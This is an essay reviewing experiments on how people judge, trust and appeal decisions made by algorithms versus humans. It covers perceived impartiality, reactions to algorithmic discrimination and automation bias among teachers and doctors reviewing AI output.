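| Adverse decisions | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 300 | 500 |
| Wrong decisions contested | 90 (30%) | 70 (14%) |
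| Right decisions contested | 235 (5%) | 225 (5%) |
| Decisions overturned | 84 | 67 |
| Share of uncontested decisions that are wrong | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Group B has two-thirds more errors, but group A wins more appeals and has a slightly higher overturn rate. An overseer who relied on appeals would first look for a problem with group A's decisions. Appeals would also widen the gap in errors, because they correct 24% of group A's errors and only 11% of group B's.

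Money is one reason groups might differ like this. In his Psyche essay, Huq discusses the algorithm that predicted British students' A-level grades in 2020. Critics accused the algorithm of favouring wealthier schools. If wealthier students also appealed more, they would get their low grades corrected and keep any grades that were too high.

Perceived impartiality could also reduce appeals. Claudy and colleagues found that people were more willing to choose an AI interviewer when they imagined being looked down on. People who expect prejudice from human officials have more reason to welcome a machine, and may be slower to suspect it of a mistake. After an organisation automates its decisions, appeals could then fall most among the groups that officials had treated worst, though this is a guess.

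Complaints can still help find groups that suffer more harm. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) developed a statistical test that searches for such groups as reports arrive. They tried it on data about mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, and it identified groups that researchers already knew about, using only a fraction of the original data. However, the test supports conclusions about true rates of harm only if the way people report meets certain conditions. In the table, wronged people in group A are twice as likely to complain as those in group B, so the number of successful complaints makes the wrong group look more harmed. An audit could reveal this, but it would need a larger sample. Reviewing 200 uncontested decisions from each group would often fail to show a clear difference, but reviewing 400 from each would usually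 show one.

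## Why the experiments disagree

An audit can show how many wrong decisions people left uncontested, but not why. People's beliefs about machines are part of the reason, but experiments on those beliefs conflict. Choi and Chao's participants thought an AI was fairer than a manager after a serious loss, whereas Treyger and colleagues found that people were far more likely to call a process unfair when an AI ran it. The studies used different questions, participants and types of decision.

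### Less biased but less trusted

Some of the conflict disappears if we treat impartiality and accuracy as separate beliefs. Treyger and colleagues asked survey respondents to compare humans and AI in general. A slight majority thought AI made less biased decisions, but respondents clearly favored humans on accuracy and transparency.

The wording of a question can favour machines or humans. Choi and Chao's measure of fairness was mostly about impartiality, where machines do well. Treyger and colleagues asked how fair the process was, so respondents could also count mistakes and secrecy against it.

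People who think a machine is less biased may still not like its decisions. Demirdag's (2022) UCLA doctoral dissertation, *Consumer Responses to Algorithmic Decisions*, reports four studies of perceived bias with 3,121 participants. Participants saw algorithmic decisions as less biased than human ones, yet trusted them less and were less satisfied with them, a pattern Demirdag calls "bias tolerance". The apparent bias of human decisions lowered satisfaction, but the human's emotionality raised it by more. The pattern had exceptions where emotion seemed irrelevant, such as handling data or buying material goods.

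Demirdag's finding seems to conflict with the view that apparent impartiality makes people accept decisions. In Choi and Chao's clicking game, a decider who seemed unemotional also seemed fairer. But Demirdag studied decisions that algorithms make on a consumer's behalf, and a consumer may hope that a human will care what she wants. Someone facing a penalty may worry more about spite. This difference could explain why the findings disagree, but none of the researchers tested it.

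### What the task demands

People may also trust machines with some kinds of decision and not others. In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, Lee (2018) asked 228 Americans to read about one of four decisions at work, made by either a manager or an algorithm. On tasks that need human judgment, participants rated the algorithm as less fair than the manager. Lee had expected the opposite, because those tasks leave more room for a manager's bias.

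| Decision | Manager | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning maintenance work in a factory | 6.21 | 5.90 |
| Calling a barista in to work at short notice | 3.96 | 3.61 |
| Choosing job applicants to interview | 5.78 | 4.20 |
| Evaluating a call-centre worker | 6.11 | 3.39 |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, while the other two are large. Participants again distinguished impartiality from competence in their comments. One wrote that the factory algorithm "has no bias". Another worried that a good job applicant might "not hit the key phrases".

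Lee's experiment is limited evidence about refusals, because most of the scenarios didn't include one. Participants read that the algorithm reviewed an applicant's CV, but not that it rejected him. The only plainly unwelcome decision was the barista's extra shift, and most participants objected to the short notice regardless of who had decided. Lee ran the experiment in September 2016, when many participants doubted that a computer could judge tone of voice. People who now talk to chatbots every day may think differently.

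The type of task doesn't explain the later results well. Marking a mathematics exercise is fairly mechanical, yet the pupils in Zhang and colleagues' study preferred their teacher's mark. Deciding which of two interns deserves credit for a project takes judgment, yet the interns who were denied credit in Choi and Chao's study rated the AI as fairer.

### Whose loss it is

People also judge fairness by what they stand to gain. Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *When AI is fairer than humans*, ran three experiments with 1,880 Americans. An AI or a human made a financial decision that helped the participant, harmed them or didn't affect them. Participants thought the decision-maker was fairer and more moral when an unfair decision benefited them than when it benefited somebody else. This bias was weaker for the AI, partly because participants liked it less and thought it had less of a mind.

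If self-interest affects ratings of humans more, a loss should hurt the human's rating more than the AI's. Whether the AI then comes out ahead depends on where the two started:

AI's lead after a loss = (fall in human's rating − fall in AI's rating) − human's lead after a win

In Choi and Chao's first study, this gives (1.84 − 0.89) − 0.23 = 0.72 points in the AI's favour. The formula is only arithmetic, but it shows how the result could reverse. If participants start with much more trust in the human, the AI can lose less trust and still end up less trusted. Someone reading about a stranger's loss has less reason to resent either decider, so the human may keep most of the initial lead. That would help explain why humans did better in Lee's scenarios and in the stories that Treyger and colleagues used.

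However, people can also prefer a human decision-maker after losing something themselves. Jones-Jang and Park (2023), in *How do people react to AI failure?*, had 541 American adults read about either a patient who died after surgery or a lawsuit in which they failed to recover their own stolen life savings. On a five-point scale, participants rated human surgeons and juries at 2.72 for fairness and AI ones at 2.28. The pattern was the same in both scenarios, although only the lawsuit was about the participant's own loss.

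Jones-Jang and Park tested two explanations for the gap of 0.44 points. Participants thought the AI had less control over the outcome, and excusing it for this raised its rating by only 0.03 points. They also thought it had performed less consistently, which lowered its rating by 0.10. The net effect of 0.07 points leaves 0.37 points of the gap unexplained.

### How wrong the decision looks

A second experiment by Jones-Jang and Park suggests a better explanation. They asked 599 people to imagine losing a lawsuit or failing to get their dream job. In the job scenario, experts had put the applicant's chance of success at either 97% or 50%. Participants judged the AI more harshly than the human when the chance was 97%, but judged the two similarly when it was 50%.

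Jones-Jang and Park conclude that people expect machines to be perfect and are disappointed when they aren't. But the 97% was the experts' estimate of the applicant's chance of getting the job, not the AI's accuracy. A rejection looks like a mistake when the applicant was almost certain to be hired, and like bad luck when the odds were even. Participants may have been readier to blame a machine for a decision that looked wrong.

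This explanation fits more of the evidence than the type of task does. Treyger and colleagues described a well-qualified applicant and an eligible claimant, so readers had good reason to suspect an error. The driver in Choi and Chao's crash scenario had been speeding, so the penalty could seem deserved. The pupils' mathematics mark is again the exception, because it didn't look obviously wrong.

People also compare a machine's mistakes with those they expect from a human. In the forecasting research in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, participants abandoned an AI when its error was larger than they expected a human's to be, but not when it had made the same error as a human forecaster. Most of the scenarios about refusals don't give an error rate for the machine or the human, so participants have to guess both. Two studies can then disagree because their participants guessed differently.

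### Choosing beforehand and judging afterwards

People's preference for a decider may not match their opinion of its decisions. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) measured both in the same people, with real money at stake. Participants, nearly all students, earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a puzzle. Researchers then paired them up and let them choose whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's tokens. The human was a stranger whose pay did not depend on the decision. The algorithm drew on what 506 people in an earlier survey had considered fair.

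Participants chose the algorithm 63% of the time in one version of the experiment and 64% in another, where everyone could see which of two paintings the others preferred. Seeing these preferences gave the human a possible reason for favouritism. Participants seemed to notice this risk, because they rated decisions lower, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, when preferences were visible. But a taste in paintings is a weak reason to expect prejudice. When Claudy and colleagues described a human known to be prejudiced, the direction of the prejudice strongly affected people's choices.

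After seeing the results, participants rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher than the algorithm's for both fairness and satisfaction. This gap remained after Chugunova and Luhan controlled for how many tokens people had received and whether the decision followed a recognisable principle, such as equal shares. The algorithm was also less consistent, as 13% of its decisions followed no single principle, compared with 3% of the humans'. An inconsistent decision lowered the fairness rating by 1.38 points whoever made it, so the algorithm's extra inconsistency would have lowered its average rating by another 0.10 × 1.38 = 0.14 points.

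The human's advantage may have depended on the result. In one analysis, people who hadn't lost tokens were 0.37 points more satisfied when a human made the decision, but people who had lost tokens showed no such gap. Miazek and Bocian's findings would predict this pattern. The evidence is weak, though, because the difference missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and a larger analysis didn't find it.

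Timing alone doesn't reconcile the studies either. Chugunova and Luhan's participants preferred the machine before the decision and the human after it. Most of Claudy and colleagues' job applicants wanted a human beforehand, while participants who lost out in Choi and Chao's study rated the machine higher afterwards. Job applicants may hope to win over an interviewer, but participants had no way to influence the stranger dividing the tokens.

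Other factors also affect the choice beforehand. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), the full article on Bambauer and Risch's survey, concludes that cost, speed and accuracy strongly influence consumers' preferences. *People Prefer Moral Discretion to Algorithms* (Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2022) suggests that people may reject an algorithm for moral decisions because they want human discretion, even if they don't doubt the quality of its decisions.

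People can also prefer an AI without acting any differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind changed their decisions. This is a reason not to assume that people who rate an AI favourably will appeal its decisions less often, although the experiment tested advice rather than refusals.

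### Which human, and which participants

The people whom the studies compare with machines differ widely. Jones-Jang and Park described their surgeon as a veteran with a Harvard degree but called the AI only an "AI Robot Doctor", so the AI's lower rating may partly reflect its missing credentials. Choi and Chao matched their manager and AI more closely.

The pupils studied by Zhang and colleagues compared an AI with their own mathematics teacher. They rated their acceptance of the teacher's mark at 4.48 on a seven-point scale and the AI's at 3.47. The same explanation, that the pupils had skipped steps, raised the perceived fairness of the teacher's mark from 3.17 to 3.99 on a five-point scale but the AI's only from 2.86 to 3.11, so the gap grew from 0.31 to 0.88. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pupils' attachment to their teachers and limited experience of algorithmic marking outweighed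 any belief that machines are objective. Adding a human examiner whom the pupils had never met would test whether attachment matters, and randomly assigning individual pupils would rule out differences between the four classes as an explanation.

The alternative to an algorithm isn't always a person using judgment. Johnson and Zhang, in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, asked parents about ways to allocate scarce school resources, comparing algorithms with professional judgment, administrative rules, lotteries and petitions. An algorithm may seem cold compared with a teacher but attentive compared with a lottery. People's reactions could also depend on what they are used to. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, examined this in two studies with 1,199 people, and propose presenting an algorithm as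 the conventional choice to counter the harsher judgment of its mistakes.

The results don't divide neatly by country or date. Chinese seventh-graders preferred a teacher, but students at an Asian university preferred an AI after a loss, and some studies of American adults have favoured humans while others have favoured AI. Results favoured humans in both Lee's data from 2016 and Zhang and colleagues' article from 2026. But the mix of people sampled within a country can change the size of the effect. In the American survey by Treyger and colleagues, white respondents marked AI down more than minority respondents did for fairness, accuracy and transparency, so a sample with more white respondents would tend to look more hostile to AI.

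None of the main studies below counted real challenges.

| Study | Participant's role | Outcome | Response | Who did better | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and Chao | Mostly imagined own case | Win or loss | Fairness, acceptance | Machine, after serious losses | None |
| Treyger and colleagues | Read about someone else, then imagined being them | Loss | Fairness, intentions | Human | Intention only |
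| Lee | Read about someone else | Mostly unstated | Fairness, trust, emotion | Human on judgment tasks | None |
| Jones-Jang and Park | Own case or someone else's | Loss | Fairness | Human | None |
| Chugunova and Luhan | Own earnings | Gain or loss | Choice, fairness, satisfaction | Machine before, human after | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Imagined own mark | Loss | Fairness, acceptance | Human | None |

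### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would count appeals that cost something and could win real money. Suppose researchers pay people to sort 200 customer messages each, with a £10 bonus for anyone who gets at least 90% right. A human assessor and a program each check the same 20 answers from each person and decide who gets the bonus. Because they check only a sample, they will refuse some people who earned it. The researchers have a full answer key, so they know which refusals are wrong.

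Researchers could have a human and a program judge the same cases, keep only the refusals on which the two agree, and randomly choose whose decision counts. Each notice would name that decider. People refused by the human and people refused by the program would then get equally accurate decisions, and the researchers wouldn't have to lie to anyone. Half of the notices in each group would also state how many of these refusals are wrong, for example one in five, and the other half would leave this out.

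Anyone refused could pay for a different person to check all 200 answers and correct any error. The fee would be £1 for half of the participants and £3 for the rest, again at random. Since the review corrects every error, R is 1, and appealing is worthwhile if

E × £10 > fee

Appealing is worth the £1 fee only if a participant thinks the chance of error is at least 10%, and worth the £3 fee only if they think it is at least 30%. A participant who knows only that one refusal in five is wrong should therefore pay £1 but not £3. The researchers would wait until people had chosen whether to appeal before asking how likely they thought an error was, because asking earlier might prompt some of them to appeal.

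If the program's label reduces appeals only when the notice omits the error rate, people were probably treating the label as evidence of accuracy. If it reduces appeals even when everyone knows the rate, perceived impartiality or some other feeling about machines may be responsible, and the answers about E would help show which. More appeals against the program would support the view that people distrust machines. If raising the fee changes the number of appeals far more than changing the label does, cost matters more, at least within this range of fees. Both deciders are equally accurate, so greater accuracy couldn't justify appealing the program's decisions less often.

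The experiment would need about 900 refused participants per label to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the contest rate from 20% to 15%. To detect the same fall among people who were wrongly refused, it would need about 4,500 refused participants per label, because only one refusal in five is wrong.

A £10 bonus also matters much less than a job or medical treatment. An insurer could run the experiment with real claims by taking refusals on which its staff and software agreed, and labelling some as decided by staff and others as decided by software. If people normally contest 3 in every 1,000 refusals, detecting a halving of that rate would take roughly 16,000 refusals per label, fewer than American marketplace insurers together issue in a few hours.

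## Whether people object to discrimination by a machine

Such an experiment would count all wrong refusals alike, but some are easier to recognise than others. A borrower can check whether the salary in her file is correct. Someone who suspects discrimination usually has to guess, because a single refusal nearly always has a possible innocent explanation. People often decide by asking whether the decision-maker seems prejudiced. A manager's remarks about women can show prejudice, but a program has no feelings about any group. Someone who looks for a motive may therefore conclude at once that the program did not discriminate, even if it makes far more errors about her group than about others, which can happen without any motive.

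Discrimination is the hardest test of whether people will contest a machine's decisions, because people who believe machines are impartial may not notice that one has discriminated against them.

### The same bias from a recruiter and a program

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) describes eight studies that recruited 3,978 people. Most participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women as software engineers, although many applied. Either an HR specialist or an algorithm had systematically given women fewer stars than men at the first stage of screening. The researchers based the scenario on an Amazon recruiting tool, which was scrapped after it marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

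In the first study, participants mostly agreed that both deciders had discriminated, rating the algorithm at 80 out of 100 and the specialist at 89. Ratings of prejudiced motives differed more, averaging 54 for the algorithm and 72 for the specialist, a gap of 0.69 standard deviations.

The second study, with 770 people after exclusions, also measured outrage. It averaged 61.1 when the algorithm discriminated and 73.4 when the specialist did, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations. Participants rated the algorithm 15.3 points lower for prejudice, and each point of prejudice was associated with about 0.85 points of outrage. Multiplying the two gives 13 points, so inferred prejudice can statistically account for all of the 12.3-point gap in outrage. However, participants who were already angry may have rated the decider as more prejudiced.

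The difference in outrage among the first 240 participants could have been due to chance, so Bigman and colleagues filed a plan to recruit more. Adding people after an inconclusive result makes a false positive more likely, but five further studies, covering race, age and gender, found the same pattern, with gaps from 0.26 to 0.80. The smallest gap came from the largest sample, about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the British population, and is probably the best guide to the general public.

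Ignorance of technology doesn't seem to explain the gap. Among 155 workers at Norwegian technology firms, the gap was 0.34, and it was wider among those who said they knew more about AI.

### Who wrote the program

People can also attribute a motive to whoever built the software. In the sixth study, some participants read that the algorithm came from a firm run by men, where 95% of the programmers were men and women earned less than men. Others read that it came from a firm run by women, where half the programmers were women and pay was equal. The ratings below are on seven-point scales.

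| Who or what discriminated | Perceived prejudice | Outrage |
|---|---|---|
| HR specialist | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Algorithm from the sexist firm | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Algorithm, makers not described | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Algorithm from the egalitarian firm | 3.79 | 4.96 |

Outrage at the two firms' algorithms differed by 0.79 standard deviations, nearly three times the gap between the specialist and an algorithm whose makers were not described. The algorithm with sexist makers provoked as much outrage as the human. This is better evidence that motive matters, because the researchers varied motive instead of only measuring it. However, some participants may just have been angry at how the firm treated its own staff. The rejected women were no better off in any version, so an employer could soften the reaction to a biased tool by advertising who programmed it, without making the tool any fairer.

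In the next study, describing the algorithm as having humanlike tastes and opinions raised its prejudice rating from 46 to 60 out of 100, but outrage stayed at 52. This complicates the idea that perceived prejudice drives outrage. Bigman and colleagues suggest that people are also more forgiving of a machine that resembles a person.

In the last study, 225 men read that rejected women were suing the company for intentional discrimination, which requires proof of a prejudiced motive. The men's agreement that the company was liable averaged 49 out of 100 when an algorithm had discriminated and 67 when a specialist had, a gap of 0.61 standard deviations. But participants who doubted that a program could have such a motive were partly applying the rule they had been given. The study doesn't show how people would judge a disparate impact claim like Derek Mobley's, which needs no proof of intent.

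### From outrage to action

Contesting a decision means taking on the organisation behind it, and the difference in outrage at the organisation is less clear. In the third study, participants rated their outrage at the company before and after learning about the discrimination. Outrage rose from 23.6 to 64.5 when the company used an algorithm and from 11.4 to 60.2 when it used a specialist. The increase was smaller for the algorithm, but some people had already disliked the company for using one, and the final ratings were not reliably different. When participants in another study compared two discriminating companies, they judged the one with the algorithm a little less harshly (54 against 60).

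None of the eight studies measured complaints, appeals or collective action, although Bigman and colleagues warn that weaker outrage might make people less likely to act together. The closest was the study in which Norwegian workers said how far the company should apologise, investigate itself and try to hire more women. Their answers didn't differ reliably according to whether the algorithm or the human had made the decisions.

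In *When AI is sexist*, Akay, Kanero and Bagci (2026) gave 337 people in Türkiye and 342 in the United States an invented news report about AI discriminating against women, humans discriminating against women, or an unrelated industry. Readers saw the AI as less of a threat to women than the humans, but they were about as willing to donate, protest or sign a petition for women's equal treatment after reading about AI as after reading about humans.

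The experiment couldn't show whether the lack of outrage at AI sexism makes people less willing to act, because even people who read about human sexism were not reliably more willing to act than those who read about the unrelated industry. Willingness to support women's equality also differs from willingness to complain about a particular employer.

In *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026) searched a US government database of complaints about financial companies and found 2,244 from older people that mentioned algorithms, software, computers or automation. Of these, 264 also used words related to bias or unfairness, and they were more negative in tone. The database includes only people who complained, so it can't show how many suffered discrimination and said nothing. The search terms were also loose, since one would match any complaint that cited the Fair Credit Reporting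 Act.

### Where people think the bias comes from

*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) contradicts the claim that machines seem less prejudiced. Across four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. This was a conference poster, and it doesn't seem to have led to a full article. Bigman worked on both of the conflicting projects, so the disagreement isn't simply between rival laboratories.

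The abstract does not explain the reversal. Perhaps people have no settled idea of why algorithms discriminate. The 183 people whom Bigman and colleagues asked about a biased screening algorithm agreed about equally that it copied past decisions, reflected its programmers' views and made its own independent decisions. Someone who pictures a sexist programmer may see as much prejudice in the program as in a person. A small change in a story's wording could then change the result.

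Sarial-Abi and Giannetti think members of the affected groups object most when an algorithm seems to sort them as a prejudiced human would. In their experiments, Black Americans read about a hospital chain whose facial recognition system had discriminated against Black doctors. Their willingness to recommend the hospitals averaged 3.24 on a seven-point scale if they read that the system had learned from unrepresentative data, and 4.04 if they read no explanation. Black participants also thought worse of a car insurer if its algorithm had used proxies, meaning facts such as postcodes that stand in for race.

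Women who read about a university's biased course offers reacted in the opposite way, rating the university 4.66 when told the algorithm had relied on statistics about women and 4.11 when given no explanation. An organisation might therefore get a milder response by saying its discrimination was based on statistics. These experiments had no human decision-maker, so they can't show when people would see an algorithm as more prejudiced than a person.

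In most of these studies, participants read that discrimination had happened. Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021), in *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, tested whether people recognise it in the first place. They found that people were less likely to see a gender or racial disparity as biased when it came from an algorithm. They argue that this is because people expect an algorithm to apply the same rules to everyone.

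Binns and colleagues' interviewees made much the same complaint when they said that a computer took no account of the individual. People can thus think a program heartless because it ignores individuals, and think it incapable of discrimination for the same reason. But a program that ignores individuals can still discriminate. A rule that marks down long career breaks applies to everyone, but it keeps more women than men out of jobs if more women have taken such breaks.

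### Choosing the program over a man

People who expect human prejudice may welcome a machine, and there is some evidence of this among women. Pethig and Kroenung (2022), in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, asked 76 unemployed American women to choose whether a person or an algorithm would assess their chances of finding work, with a small bonus depending on the result. When the human assessor was a man, 66% chose the algorithm, compared with 39% when the assessor was a woman.

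A second study used an imaginary application for a dream job. Of 164 women, 46% chose the algorithm when the alternative was a man and 25% when it was a woman, so most preferred the human in either case. In a third study, about an internal promotion, women again leaned towards the human on average, though less so when the human was a man.

Pethig and Kroenung think the algorithm appeals to women because it seems more objective than a man. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the difference in perceived objectivity narrowly missed statistical significance. The women were also choosing the evaluator they thought would give them the best chance, and none of them was rejected. A woman who chose the algorithm to avoid a sexist manager might feel especially let down if it rejected her.

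Other findings on who trusts machines are mixed. Klöpper, describing research with Uwe Messer, reports that women were less likely than men to feel unfairly treated by managers who used algorithms. But in a Pew survey cited by Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 45% of Black respondents considered financial algorithms unfair, compared with 25% of white respondents. Expecting prejudice from humans evidently doesn't always make people trust software. And in a 604-person experiment that Poong Oh helped to run, people of colour rated an algorithm as less fair and less trustworthy when it discriminated against them.

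### When the pattern is in plain sight

People object to a discriminatory algorithm when they are told what it does. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked 1,193 Americans about software that advised on job interviews or bail. Some read that it favoured historically privileged groups when candidates were otherwise similar. Others read that it favoured groups that had suffered discrimination (the "affirmative" version) or that it treated everyone equally, and the rest were not told whom it favoured.

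Participants across the political spectrum condemned the version that favoured the privileged, but they disagreed about the affirmative version. For hiring, liberals rated it about as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated it about as badly as favouring the privileged. For bail, the disagreement was between white participants and others. People may therefore agree that a program favours one group and still disagree about whether it has wronged anyone.

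The people who were told nothing about whom the software favoured are the closest to real applicants, and they rated it well above the discriminatory version on fairness, trust, objectivity and support. Reading beforehand about the history of discrimination in hiring or bail did not detectably change how people rated any version. Lima and colleagues didn't include a human decider, so their results don't conflict with the finding that human discrimination causes more outrage than machine discrimination.

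A rejected applicant can learn very little about such a pattern from her own case. Suppose a program passes 20% of men and 14% of equally qualified women. A woman who thinks there is a 50% chance that it is biased in this way, and otherwise passes 20% of both, then gets a rejection. Her estimate should rise only to

0.86 ÷ (0.86 + 0.80) = 52%

An investigator with the results for 1,000 men and 1,000 women would see 200 men and 140 women pass. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times. If a manager had told the applicant that women don't last in the job, she would have had good reason to complain without any statistics, but a program rarely gives her that kind of evidence.

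Discrimination law that relies on individual complaints is therefore likely to miss more bias when a machine makes the decision. An agency that chose its investigations by counting complaints might spend most of its time on prejudiced managers, even if biased software had rejected more people. Proving motive is another obstacle. Lima and colleagues note that most real cases of algorithmic discrimination wouldn't count as disparate treatment in the United States, because that requires intent, whereas many could qualify as direct discrimination in the European Union. Someone with access to many applicants' records has to find the pattern of bias first. This could be a regulator, a lawyer bringing a group claim or a firm auditing for bias.

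People may not object to discrimination by a machine even when they can see it. *Gender Representation and the Adoption of Hiring Algorithms* describes how MBA students and executives judged hiring algorithms whose effects they could see. They were half as likely to adopt an algorithm that reduced the number of women hired, even slightly. They showed no such reluctance over country of origin or over age, which is at issue in Mobley's case.

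## Whether professionals correct and report machine errors

Someone who recognises that a program has treated her unfairly still needs a person with authority to agree. Her appeal usually goes to a professional, such as a caseworker or examiner, who can see the program's decision while reviewing the appeal. If reviewers defer to the program, they are unlikely to correct its errors, and people who learn this have little reason to appeal. Many organisations also rely on professionals to catch errors before anyone complains.

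### A wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested how well 1,339 teachers in Greece corrected a wrong mark. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise in the teacher's own subject, with a first mark of 5 out of 10 and a checklist showing which of the answer's five parts were correct. The first mark was either too harsh, because four parts were correct and the work deserved 8, or too lenient, because one part was correct and it deserved 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI had given the 5, then asked what mark the exercise deserved.

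They measured the remaining error with what they call the grading fairness gap:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

Suppose the work deserves an 8 and a teacher raises the mark from 5 to 7. Her gap is |7 − 8| = 1. If she had left the mark at 5, it would have been 3.

| First mark | Fair mark | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
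| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the first mark was too harsh, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%, compared with the colleague's label, after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county, age and other characteristics. The unadjusted difference between the averages is 0.20 points, or about 14%, which is also well within the interval.

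Either way, the effect is modest. An extra 0.30 points is equivalent to one more teacher in ten leaving the mark at 5 instead of raising it to 8. Even with the checklist in front of them, teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark removed only about half of the three-point error on average.

When the first mark was too lenient, the label made no reliable difference, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, so the label may still have mattered. A combined analysis found that the label's effect differed between the harsh and lenient versions. However, the public part of the plan registered before the study, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), doesn't mention these versions. Goulas and Megalokonomou planned to compare the two labels among 600 teachers, and if we average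 the published results across both versions, the AI label widens the gap by only about 0.1 points. Part of the registration is private, so they may have planned the split all along.

The harsh version matters more for appeals, because people rarely contest a mark for being too high. But someone reviewing an appeal would also read the pupil's complaint, and a complaint that pointed out the four correct answers might influence them more than the label.

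The label had a reliable effect on responses to harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes younger, more qualified and more confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The paper's claim is more cautious because the intervals for some groups overlap.

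### Why low opinions of the AI didn't help

After giving their own mark, teachers rated the AI or colleague that had given the first one. They rated the AI as less able, fair and responsible than a colleague, yet corrected less of its overly harsh marking. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*.

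Her explanation is that strictness makes an AI look competent. To support it, Goulas and colleagues estimated how much of the 0.30-point difference each rating could account for:

| Teachers' rating of the first grader | Indirect effect on the gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Ability | 0.218 (0.106 to 0.329) |
| Responsibility | 0.143 (0.026 to 0.260) |
| Good intentions | 0.057 (−0.020 to 0.135) |
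| Fairness | 0.027 (−0.014 to 0.069) |
| Understandable reasons | −0.008 (−0.023 to 0.008) |

Ability seems to account for 73% of the difference and responsibility for about 48%. The two add up to more than 100% because teachers who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too.

The explanation has a problem with its arithmetic. Each indirect effect is a product:

indirect effect = change in the rating caused by the AI label × change in the gap per point of rating

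Teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague, so the first number should be negative. The product can then be positive only if the second number is also negative. That would mean teachers corrected the mark more fully when they thought the grader more able, whereas deference to competence would lead them to correct it less. The paper's discussion of these estimates is based on the assumption that the AI label raised perceived ability, which contradicts the ratings reported elsewhere in the paper unless the statistical adjustments reversed the sign.

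Teachers rated the AI about the same whether its mark was harsh or lenient, so the ratings also don't show that strictness made the AI look better. But they rated the colleague lower after a harsh mark. Teachers may have been especially ready to overrule a harsh colleague rather than especially deferential to the AI. Testing this would have required a third group who saw the same 5 without being told where it came from.

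If that is what happened, perceived impartiality could be part of the reason. A teacher may correct a harsh colleague's mark because she suspects the colleague was in a bad mood or disliked the pupil, but she has no such reason to correct a program's mark. Similarly, Choi and Chao found that when people lost out, their ratings of a human fell further than their ratings of an AI.

But the evidence for this is weak. Fairness and good intentions are the two ratings closest to impartiality, and neither reliably explained the difference. Even at the upper ends of their intervals, fairness would account for less than a quarter of it and good intentions for just under half. An impartial grader has no favourites, so a belief in the program's impartiality should have protected its lenient marks as well as its harsh ones, and there was no sign of that. Teachers also gave their ratings after marking,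 so some may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to justify their own marking. Perceived impartiality may have contributed, but this experiment gives little reason to think it was the main cause.

The mismatch between opinions and corrections also appears outside teaching. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, most of them nurses, reported less trust in incorrect AI recommendations than in correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. A reviewer may doubt a recommendation and accept it anyway because checking it is difficult or takes time.

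### When professionals follow bad advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two forms this error can take. In an error of commission, a professional follows wrong advice. For example, a teacher might accept an AI's mark even though the checklist contradicts it. In an error of omission, a professional fails to act because the system didn't prompt them to. For example, a fraud investigator might never open a file because the software didn't flag it.

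Training doesn't reliably prevent professionals from following machine errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. The doctors given these errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given unaltered advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7).

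The trial had no group working without AI, so some of that drop may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice. It also had no group that received the same errors from a human consultant. Most research on automation bias lacks that human comparison, so it shows that professionals follow bad advice from machines but not that they would have resisted it from a person. The teacher experiment is valuable because it includes the comparison.

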